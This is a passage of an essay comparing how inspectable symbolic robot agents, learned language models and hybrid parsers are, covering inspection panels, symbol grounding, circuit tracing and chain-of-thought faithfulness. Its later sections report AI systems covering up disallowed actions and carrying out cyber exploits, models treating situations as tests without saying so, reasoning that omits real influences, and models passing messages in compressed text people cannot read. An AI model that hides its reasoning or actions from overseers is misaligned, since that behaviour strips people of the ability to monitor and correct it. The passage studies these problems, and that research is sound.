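Daniel then asks the robot to investigate further. The robot uses a tool to search the ship's service log, which has 16 entries covering two years, and reports what it finds. Both now know that the thermostat is too old and should be replaced.

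After a wrong repair, an investigator would probably want to see this step most, because the evidence settles the diagnosis here. Oruganti and colleagues describe it in one sentence, as similar to the earlier processing plus a call to the tool. They don't print a representation of the log entry or new values for the two hypotheses. The argument also has a gap. The hypothesis was that the thermostat was in poor repair, but the log showed that it was old, and old thermostats often work. An investigator could look for the missing inference in the reasoning transcript.

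### The request for a new thermostat

Daniel then says "Go fetch a new thermostat". The TMR is an instance of REQUEST-ACTION-FETCH with THERMOSTAT.1 as its THEME. REQUEST-ACTION-FETCH and DESCRIBE-MECHANICAL-PROBLEM are both the same kind of mixture as the "Show Flight" category that McShane and colleagues criticised. This may do little harm here if REQUEST-ACTION-FETCH inherits most of its content from the general concept REQUEST-ACTION, but the trace doesn't show whether it does.

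The TMR represents "new" as a very low AGE, but Daniel presumably means an unused replacement. The robot might reject a thermostat that has spent ten years in its box in the ship's stores as too old, even though it would suit him. Anyone who reads the TMR can spot this problem before the robot sets off and correct the lexicon entry for "new".

OntoAgent makes a plan, FETCH.1, from the script for fetching and puts it on the agenda. Before it carries out a step, it compares what the plan requires with its situation model, which holds the objects and events that matter to the current task. FETCH.1 requires the thermostat's identifying features, which aren't in the situation model, so OntoAgent looks for a metascript, a general script for managing other plans, that could help it get them. It finds one for asking a teammate, and the robot says "What does the thermostat look like?" Daniel describes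 it, and the robot acknowledges the answer.

An observer can trace the robot's question to a particular unmet precondition, which is a better explanation than most software gives for its questions. But the robot asked only because a person had written that precondition into the script.

The robot now carries out four tactical plans in order: SEARCH, HOLD, RETURN and DROP. SEARCH needs the features Daniel has supplied and a location, which OntoAgent gets from its memory of earlier events. RETURN uses Daniel's position, and DROP uses the floor.

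The robot could also have headed for the stores with the WAYPOINT command, which drives it to given coordinates. OntoAgent would then have had to monitor the sensor data itself and send a STOP command when the thermostat came into view. OntoAgent is too slow for that, and the robot would already have driven past. With SEARCH, the tactical layer monitors the sensor data and stops the robot.

Oruganti and colleagues describe this choice as reasoning about consequences, but they also say that the script already records what each command requires of each layer. An inspector can find the reason for the choice in the script, though the person who wrote it did much of the reasoning. The choice also makes the next part of the run harder to inspect, because once OntoAgent has issued SEARCH, the panels can show the objects the robot detects but not why it looked where it did.

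### How the robot describes what it sees

The tactical layer looks first for anything like a thermostat and then for the right label, because the first search is easier. When it finds a candidate, it stops the robot and sends the object's features to OntoAgent, which builds a VMR from them and compares it with the features it expects. If Daniel had described a brass thermostat, OntoAgent would check whether the VMR also gave brass as the material. When the features match, the robot picks up the thermostat, takes it to Daniel and puts it down.

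McShane and colleagues planned a resource called the "opticon" to support this process. It is the visual counterpart of the lexicon and pairs visual patterns with meanings, so an agent could treat a nod as a "yes". They left the format of the visual half to vision experts. In 2022, they reported that they had coded the vision system's work by hand in their demonstrations.

The ship robot recognises thermostats by printed markers, not by their appearance. In 2025 Oruganti and colleagues described QR codes that link each object to its features. In 2026 they referred to fiducial markers, printed patterns that a camera can easily detect, and said that learned recognition would come later. The demonstrations therefore test whether OntoAgent can match one description to another, not whether the robot can tell a thermostat from a valve or recognise a thermostat that is dirty or half hidden.

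Markers make the record look tidier than it would be with real vision. A correctly read marker gives one definite answer, whereas a recognition model might assign 60% confidence to a thermostat and 30% to a valve. If the VMR reported only THERMOSTAT, neither the planner nor anyone watching could see that uncertainty.

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), from another group, proposes a way to preserve uncertainty about what the agent sees. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, estimates probabilities for individual facts about the scene. A symbolic planner then looks for a plan that is robust to that uncertainty. The developers have not yet built the method into a physical robot.

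### The symbol grounding problem

The names of concepts don't affect what the robot does, and the ontology defines most concepts through other concepts, which raises the question of what connects the symbols to the world. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, instead of a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". One of his examples is a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more Chinese characters.

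*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed this at symbolic AI in particular. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explicitly extends the point to formal notations such as first-order logic. It also applies to an ontology, whose property names and numbers make it more precise than a dictionary but don't connect its symbols to anything outside it.

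Harnad's solution was to build symbols up from the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises how this would work. The system first forms iconic representations, which are analogue versions of what reaches its sensors. It then reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only what distinguishes one kind of thing from another. The names of these categories are its elementary symbols, and it combines them to form the rest. A system with grounded symbols for "thermostat" and "cracked" could understand "cracked thermostat" without having seen one.

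A VMR partly achieves what Harnad proposed. It connects an instance of THERMOSTAT to an object in front of the camera well enough for the robot to bring Daniel the right part. With printed markers, however, the connection depends on a label someone attached and a list of features someone entered, so the meaning still comes from people. A learned recogniser would be closer to Harnad's proposal, because the system would sort thermostats from other objects by how they look.

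Even with learned vision, HARMONIC would differ from the system Harnad had in mind. He wrote that his hybrid "would not have an autonomous symbolic module", since its symbols would depend on underlying sensory categories. In HARMONIC, OntoAgent is a module that developers can replace. Many of OntoAgent's concepts have no sensory basis in the ship scenario. For example, the robot takes Daniel's word that the engine is hot, and nothing in the published trace connects OVERHEAT to a temperature reading.

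The HARMONIC publications use "grounded" in other senses, which can be confusing. An "ontologically grounded" representation is one that uses the ontology's vocabulary. When OntoAgent "grounds" a VMR against the expected features of an object, it matches two symbolic descriptions. Neither solves Harnad's problem. Oruganti and colleagues (2025) cite Harnad when they criticise Soar, an older cognitive architecture, for needing a lot of customisation to turn sensor data into symbols. In the same paper, their own robot uses QR codes, which let it skip most of that work.

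Harnad's problem is also narrower than the question of whether a robot understands anything. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) separates physical reference, the link between a symbol and an object, from "aboutness", the more general capacity of a system's states to be about something. A VMR doesn't settle whether a robot's states have aboutness, but an inspector doesn't need it to. Physical reference is a more practical concern, because if somebody sticks the thermostat's marker on a valve, the panels will show a clear and consistent account of the robot fetching a thermostat when it is actually fetching the valve.

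### The panels in two other demonstrations

A symbolic record can quickly become too long to read. *OntoPlan* (2026), a separate project, also uses one ontology to describe a scene and plan in it. Its rules derive new facts from those already entered. For example, if the robot is carrying an object, the object must be where the robot is. In one scene, 2,908 entered statements grew to 19,394. An inspector could read any one of them but needs software to pick out the few that matter. LEIAs have inspection panels for this.

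Nirenburg and McShane's group first used such panels in the Maryland Virtual Patient. Nirenburg and McShane, in *Cognitive Modeling for Clinical Medicine*, describe its patients as having a "body", which simulates their physiology and diseases, and a "mind", which perceives, reasons, remembers and takes part in conversation. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining* (2024), list what the panels showed:

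- what was happening in the simulated body
- what the patient felt
- what it was thinking
- what it had learned
- how it interpreted the text that the trainee doctor typed

The group designed the panels mainly to win the trust of medical educators, who would decide whether to teach with the system. Because the patient's body was also a program, the panels could in principle show how a disease caused a symptom and how that symptom led to the patient's complaint. A robot's panels can only show what happens from the point where sensor data become symbols, because its surroundings aren't a program.

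*Explaining Explaining* also describes a simulation in which a man named Danny asks a ground vehicle and a drone to find keys he lost in his apartment. The panels show the TMR of his request, the robots' thoughts, the agenda and the VMRs. Each robot has its own copy of OntoAgent, so an observer can follow the drone's reasoning separately from the ground vehicle's.

Oruganti and colleagues print the scripts behind this teamwork. The ground vehicle leads, and its script is to identify its teammates, choose a plan, check the preconditions, propose the plan and carry it out. The drone's script is mostly to wait for a plan. The ground vehicle chooses SEARCH-FOR-LOST-OBJECT and checks what information it has. Danny has already said that the objects are keys, but the agenda lists their features and where he last saw them as still missing. The ground vehicle asks about each in turn and prioritizes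 the entryway because of Danny's answer.

As the ground vehicle moves, the VMR panel displays descriptions of what the vehicle sees, such as a spot on a striped carpet. OntoAgent compares the VMRs with the KEY instance in its memory and ends the search when the features match.

The "thoughts" in these panels, like those in the Maryland Virtual Patient, are English translations of formal reasoning. Showing that they give the real causes of an action requires separate evidence.

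The panels in this demonstration also do not show how the language generator arrived at the wording of the agents' reports. When the ground vehicle finds the keys, its thoughts include the decision to tell the drone and Danny. The two reports differ because the robots work with compass directions, such as "north of the couch", while most people prefer "behind the couch". Nirenburg and colleagues say they could display how the wording was produced, along with the agents' lexicons, ontologies and memories, if users would find it helpful.

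### What the panels leave out by design

Other omissions are deliberate. The panels don't explain what drives the robots' movements, how the robots search a space, or the raw perception that comes before a VMR. Nirenburg and colleagues assign these jobs to learned components because, they argue, users don't need explanations of them. One of their examples is reaching, since a user would gain nothing from a robot's account of its own arm movements.

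That is convincing for arms and balance but much less convincing for searching. People often explain how they searched a room, for instance that they checked the shelves before the drawers. In the lost-keys demonstration, OntoAgent represents the apartment's zones, but the tactical layer determines how to move through them. If the ship robot came back without a thermostat that was behind a crate, Daniel would want to know whether it had looked there. The panels could show him what the robot had detected, but not why it hadn't looked behind the crate.

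Leaving out raw perception is also risky, since a recognition error would put a false statement into the VMR. A camera image next to the VMR would help a user catch the error, although it wouldn't explain how the recogniser produced its output.

In their 2025 paper on HARMONIC, Oruganti and colleagues claim much more broadly that people can trace and understand every decision, down to "individual motor commands". This is partly defensible, because developers design the behaviour tree and could record which branch was active whenever the robot stopped or turned. But the tactical layer's library of skills can include learned control policies and vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. A log would show which of these was running but not why it moved the arm as it did. Collision avoidance also takes priority over OntoAgent's commands, so the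 robot may stop halfway to the stores for a reason that appears in none of the four panels.

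## The case for learned models: broad competence, with inspection afterwards

HARMONIC's inspection panels don't cover its learned components, and the rival design relies on a learned component for nearly everything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the task. The agent needs no ontology or TMR. It takes "Go fetch a new thermostat" as text and outputs a command to a tool.

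Defenders of learned models argue that training on huge amounts of data gives an agent abilities that nobody could encode by hand, and that researchers can work out afterwards how the trained model works. By December 2026, the evidence for the first claim was very strong. The second claim was supported by real results, but they covered only a small part of what models do.

### The argument from scale

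Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, then at Google, made an early version of the argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced faster than tasks that look easier, such as sorting documents by topic, because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes. This work produces huge collections of inputs paired with correct outputs. People rarely label the concepts in a sentence unless researchers pay them to do it.

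Halevy and colleagues therefore advised researchers to use the data that already exist, and reported that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They also expected a long tail of rare concepts to limit ontologies. Builders had formalised the important, easy concepts, but each of the many rare ones would take too much work to formalise for the little use it would get.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), turned this into a general claim about AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He saw the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into a program, which helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Eventually a more general method overtook theirs by using far more computing power for search or learning. He attributed this to computing getting steadily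 cheaper, which lets methods that can use more of it keep improving. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that people should build in only methods that let a program discover those contents itself.

An ontology is almost exactly what Sutton advised against. The LEIA ontology had about 9,000 concepts in both 2022 and 2024, which fits his description of a plateau, although a small team and budget would explain it equally well. But Sutton's examples only show which methods score highest in the long run on measures such as games won or words transcribed correctly. Nirenburg and colleagues could accept his whole argument and still want a symbolic core so that people can tell why a program did something.

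Results since 2019 have mostly favoured Sutton. In tests reported in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 97.2% of 214 multiple-choice questions about long documents. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments on grammar in which a large model, given only two worked examples, outperformed people on almost all of the nested constructions tested, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car".

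In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The proof is written in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, so people can trust it without understanding how the model found it. Few of an agent's other actions can be checked this way. Logic alone can't show, for example, that a robot has brought the wrong thermostat.

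Lappin is more sceptical about reasoning. When models judge whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy is high on test items that resemble their training data but drops quickly on others, which Lappin takes as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. People also scored higher than the best models, 0.50 to 0.45, on the coherence of stories about a series of film images. But that experiment tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, which were no longer the strongest by late 2026, and the Riemann proof is hard to see as a product of shallow pattern matching. Lappin also concludes that models often match human performance by processing language in ways that people don't. This conclusion has held up better, and it matters more for transparency because it means that a humanlike answer may not come from a humanlike process. For example, an accompanying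 picture pulled one model's ratings of how natural sentences sound towards the middle of the scale, but had almost no such effect on people's ratings.

### Tracing an answer through the model

Nirenburg and colleagues (2024) reject the usual ways of finding out how a model produced an output. They write that "explainable AI" research produces after-the-fact rationales, which may have nothing to do with the output's real causes. They conclude that generative techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable".

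The criticism is fair for methods that use a model, or a second program, to justify an output. It doesn't apply to mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers look for causes inside the network and then change them to see whether the output changes too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes one of the field's most developed methods, which researchers at Anthropic used on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

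Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP, a large set of artificial neurons that processes each token's numbers separately. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated topics, so Ameisen and colleagues look for units that respond more specifically.

1. They train a substitute for the MLPs. It consists of millions of units called features, and it learns to reproduce what the MLPs put out. A penalty during training keeps most features switched off, so only about a hundred are active on any one token.
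2. They label the features by hand. A researcher looks at the passages that activate a feature and at the words it makes more likely, and then gives it a name such as "say a sport".
3. They run one prompt and draw a graph of which features influenced which others, and how strongly.
4. They remove the features and connections that contributed least, and group similar features together.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

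The arithmetic behind the first and third steps is fairly simple:

```
features at a layer     = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)
imitated MLP output     = sum of (W_dec · features),
                          over this layer and all earlier ones
influence of s on t     = activation of s × weight from s to t
```

x is the list of numbers the model holds for a token at that layer. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. For the third line, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention part as it was when the model processed the prompt. The influences on a feature then add up to its input, so a researcher can tell how much each one contributed.

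One of their prompts is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model continues with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that favour the name of any sport. "Michael Jordan" activates features connected with basketball, which make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. If the two paths are parallel, suppressing either group of features should change the probability of "basketball" a lot and the other group comparatively little, and the researchers found that it did. A rationale written after the event gives researchers no such prediction to test.

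In the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, one path estimates the total and another works out its last digit. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would have given 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

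*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper, reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. That explanation is easy to understand, but the graph suggests that it is false.

### How much of the computation tracing covers

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the gaps in their method. When they ran the substitute on its own in place of the 18-layer model's MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text.

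For the graphs, the researchers correct the substitute's errors so that its final output exactly matches the original model's. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no inputs. A graph can therefore show that an error node mattered to the answer, but not what it represents or where it came from. Matching outputs also don't prove that the two models work the same way, so the researchers need interventions to check. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

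Size is another problem, since a graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%, but the pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. By comparison, the TMR of the squirrel sentence has four rows. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

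The feature labels also warrant some caution. Like an ontology's concept names, they have no effect on behaviour. But a reader can check a concept's name against its recorded properties, while a feature's label is a researcher's guess from examples. For instance, one feature that Ameisen and colleagues put in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

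The most serious gap for agents is probably attention. The method freezes it, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Suppose an agent reads a ship's service log and acts on one entry while ignoring another. An investigator would want to know why the model attended to the first, but the graph doesn't show this. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tried to fill the gap by training substitutes for the attention parts as well, but only in GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards.

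### Newer methods: single neurons and English descriptions

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the substitute may be unnecessary, because a model's own neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest version of this argument. Its working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

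Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example of how the earlier impression may have arisen. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output both times, because the tool is called John the Ripper, but it looks like an arbitrary mixture if one checks only the prompts. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

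Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) likewise conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

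These methods already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for a task. The chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the task. Shone and Dunlap also use neurons to help test "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test that only asked the model questions could easily miss.

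Still, a complete list of readable neurons would resemble a lexicon more than a TMR. An investigator could use it to look up what each unit can contribute, but not to determine which of the many active units produced a given decision.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to produce a readable account of a model's state at a particular moment. They train two copies of the model. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers the model holds at some point in its processing, and describes it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

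Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those given the descriptions outperformed the baselines.

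The descriptions are about as easy to read as the "thoughts" in a LEIA's panels, but there is less reason to take them at face value. The training rewards descriptions from which the numbers can be rebuilt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly reward them for being interpretable or faithful. Two copies of the same model could in principle come to use ordinary words with private meanings, producing text that lets them rebuild the numbers but misleads human readers. The quantitative tests are reassuring because the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but an investigator would still want to confirm any important description with a second method.

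### Reading what the model writes before it answers

The easiest way to inspect a model is to read the reasoning it writes out. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. But it may omit other influences on the answer.

Researchers test for omissions in a model's reasoning by planting a known cause of its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

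*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar test of 12 reasoning models. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure.

R1's two scores suggest that the rate depends heavily on the hints, the questions and the grading method. Changing the grading method alone can make a large difference. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% when another language model judged its reasoning and 71.9% under a two-stage grading procedure, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. Omissions are common, but we can't say that any particular model omits a fixed share of its reasons.

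Users often read only the final answer, which can be much less informative than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two for 12 open-weight models, which had answered 498 exam-style questions with six kinds of misleading hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the model gave the hint's wrong answer, the reasoning and the visible answer diverged, with the hint showing up in the first but not the second. The table sets these results beside those from *Lie to Me* for six of the models:

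| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Reasoning and answer diverge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

The two papers count mentions differently, so figures in the columns can't be added or subtracted exactly. But the three models with the most candid reasoning also have the largest gaps between reasoning and answer, and someone who reads only their answers would miss nearly all of that candour.

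Tests with planted hints can understate or overstate how much a model's reasoning reveals about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counts a model as influenced if its answer matches the hint instead of the correct answer, but some of those answers may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. The researchers also know which influence to look for. When an agent does something strange in ordinary use, nobody has planted the cause, and reasoning that mentions one real influence may still leave out others.

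### Reasoning that people can't see or can't read

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

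Even when a model writes everything down, people may not be able to read it. Zhu and colleagues asked language models to compress documents without keeping them readable to humans. The results mix several languages with abbreviations, emojis, arrows and logical symbols. By the researchers' measure, the compressed text could keep 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. University students answered questions about the compressed text less accurately than questions about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. The models had no special training for this.

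Other companies' models could often read the compressed text too. Gemini scored 97.2% on the original documents and 93.5% on versions compressed by a GPT model, but 77.1% on versions compressed by Kimi.

Zhu and colleagues tested the compressed text as agent memory and as messages between agents, and it generally worked, which shows that models don't need readable English to pass information to one another. The models had to be asked for this style, so the experiment doesn't show that they drift into it by themselves, but developers have a practical incentive to use it because shorter notes take fewer tokens. A developer could have a model translate such notes back into English for an inspector, who would have to trust the translation. A LEIA's internal language is also hard for outsiders to read, but its translation into English starts from concepts that people have defined.

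### How well "unexplainable" holds up

Nirenburg and colleagues' claim is too strong for either 2024 or 2026. The Michael Jordan graph traces an output to causes inside the model, and interventions support it. But Nirenburg and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who work with an agent and must decide whether to trust it, and they treat explanations for developers as a separate concern. By that standard, their claim is close to right about current models, because nobody can give a ship's mechanic a reliable and readable account of why a language model chose one repair over another at the time it makes the choice.

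Some leading interpretability teams have also adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

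Lindsey argues mostly from urgency and doesn't say that full understanding is impossible. AI systems, including Claude, had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone had to find out why. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is the same information a LEIA's panels should display during the run.

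The prediction that generative methods "will remain" unexplainable has less support. Nirenburg and colleagues infer it from the disappointing record of explainable AI, but the 2026 work on neurons and English descriptions is better than that record would suggest. Nobody yet knows whether this work will keep pace with models that do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Lack of access is another obstacle, and better science won't remove it. Every method of looking inside a model requires its internal numbers, which the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 don't release. A hospital or shipping company that rents such a model can read its output but can't trace how it reached a decision. With open-weight models, anyone with enough expertise and computing power can try. Anthropic released its tracing software for several of these models in May 2025, but *Open-sourcing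 circuit tracing tools* cautions that the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

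## The case for combining them: a learned translator with a symbolic structure behind it

Supporters of the third position build agents in which a learned model interprets language and a symbolic structure stores, checks or executes the interpretation. For example, the model can translate "Go fetch a new thermostat" into a formal notation that ordinary software then carries out. Even a company that rents a closed model can do this. LEIAs also contain language models, but use them only for secondary tasks such as choosing a wording, not for interpreting instructions.

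These agents are only partly transparent. When a learned parser writes the representation, people can read it but can't see why the parser interpreted the words that way. How much this matters depends on how much of the agent's behaviour relies on the parse and whether a later step can catch a mistake in it.

### Putting AMR into the prompt

The simplest combination is to run a sentence through an AMR parser and add the graph to the language model's prompt, next to the sentence. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, tested this with GPT-4. They had some reason to expect a benefit. "388+12" is easier to work out than "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve", and AMR likewise drops details of wording that don't affect the meaning. But the graphs lowered GPT-4's score on four of the five tasks:

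| Task | Score without AMR | Change with AMR | Examples helped | Examples hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Detecting logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Extracting events | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

AMR did help with many individual examples, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict this, but AMR helped with only about a quarter of the examples the classifiers selected.

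Their explanation is that a language model needs something different from a representation than a purpose-built program does:

```
program built for the task:  choose g to make K(h) smallest,
                             where h(g(x)) = y
fixed language model:        choose g to make the expected error
                             of h_LLM(g(x)) smallest
```

Here x is the text, y is the right answer, g turns the text into some representation, and h turns the representation into the answer. K(h) is the length of the shortest program that computes h. In the first case, a good representation lets h be a short program. In the second case, the user can't change h_LLM, so the best representation is whatever the model already handles well, usually plain text.

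AMR also loses some of the meaning in the text. In "Her swan song disappointed her fans", the graph has a song with the modifier "swan", so it looks more like the graph for "bird song" than the one for "final performance". On two sets of paraphrases full of slang, adding AMR lowered GPT-4's scores by 6.6 and 8.8 points. A TMR could avoid this problem only if somebody had entered "swan song" in the lexicon as a phrase.

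Jin and colleagues also checked GPT-4's reasoning by hand on 50 pairs of sentences. It scored 97% at listing the similarities and differences between the two graphs, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false items. But its judgment of whether the sentences were paraphrases was consistent with its own list only 80% of the time. So a language model can describe a readable structure correctly and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

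In most later tests, AMR didn't help either. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, found that it often made small open models perform worse on short texts but helped on some long ones. With AMR, the similarity score of Llama 3.1 8B's dialogue summaries rose from 66% to 76%.

One possible objection is that the models had little practice with AMR. In 2025 Zhang and others therefore fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B on text paired with AMR, and reported gains of up to 12 points. *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan, 2026) repeated the experiment on nine tasks and added a second model, Qwen3-8B. Only two of its 36 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level, one in favour of AMR and one against, which is about as many as chance would produce.

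The earlier gains probably came from a weak baseline. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 2025 text-only model scored 35.5, while Nguyen and colleagues got 90.9 from the same model without AMR. They also found no benefit from AMR on four tasks with longer texts, including summarisation, which makes Raut and colleagues' result look like an exception. In a further test, AMR gave the models no information about who did what to whom beyond what they could already get from the text.

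These experiments used AMR, which has no ontology behind it, so they don't show that knowledge from an ontology would be equally useless to a model. They also measured accuracy, not whether people could follow what the model did. But they suggest that a symbolic structure should do a job the language model isn't already doing, such as running a computation or rejecting an impossible plan.

### Dataflow graphs: a parser that writes programs

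*Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant built at Microsoft Semantic Machines to handle questions and requests about calendars, weather, places and people. A learned parser translates each thing the user says into a short program, which the assistant runs to produce the answer or change the calendar. Each program also extends a dataflow graph, a record in which every node is one computation and the links show which results went into it.

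| The user's words | The parser's program |
|---|---|
| "When is the next retreat?" | `start(findEvent(EventSpec(name='retreat', start=after(now()))))` |
| "What day of the week is that?" | `dayOfWeek(refer())` |
| "What about in 2021?" | `revise(new=DateTimeSpec(year=2021), ...)` |

The first program searches for a future event called "retreat" and returns its start time. In the second, `refer()` resolves "that" to the start time from the previous answer. In the third, `revise` copies the earlier computation and replaces one part of it, so the assistant gives the weekday of the 2021 retreat even though the user's last question mentions neither a weekday nor a retreat. The original computation stays in the graph, so a reader can compare the two.

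Andreas and colleagues note that such a program is a query that produces a suitable response, not a formal representation of what the sentence means. The parser learned from annotated examples to translate "next" as `after(now())` here, and that step is opaque. In a LEIA, a developer could correct a misreading of "next" by editing its lexicon entry. This parser has no such entry, so fixing the misreading means adding training examples and hoping they don't cause new problems.

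The steps after the parser are much easier to inspect. A fixed rule chooses what `refer()` points to, preferring suitable nodes close to the user's previous request. If the user asks about 30 February, the part of the program that builds dates raises an error, and the assistant says there is no such day. The graph keeps the failed request, so when the user replies "I meant March", the parser only has to write a program that replaces the month.

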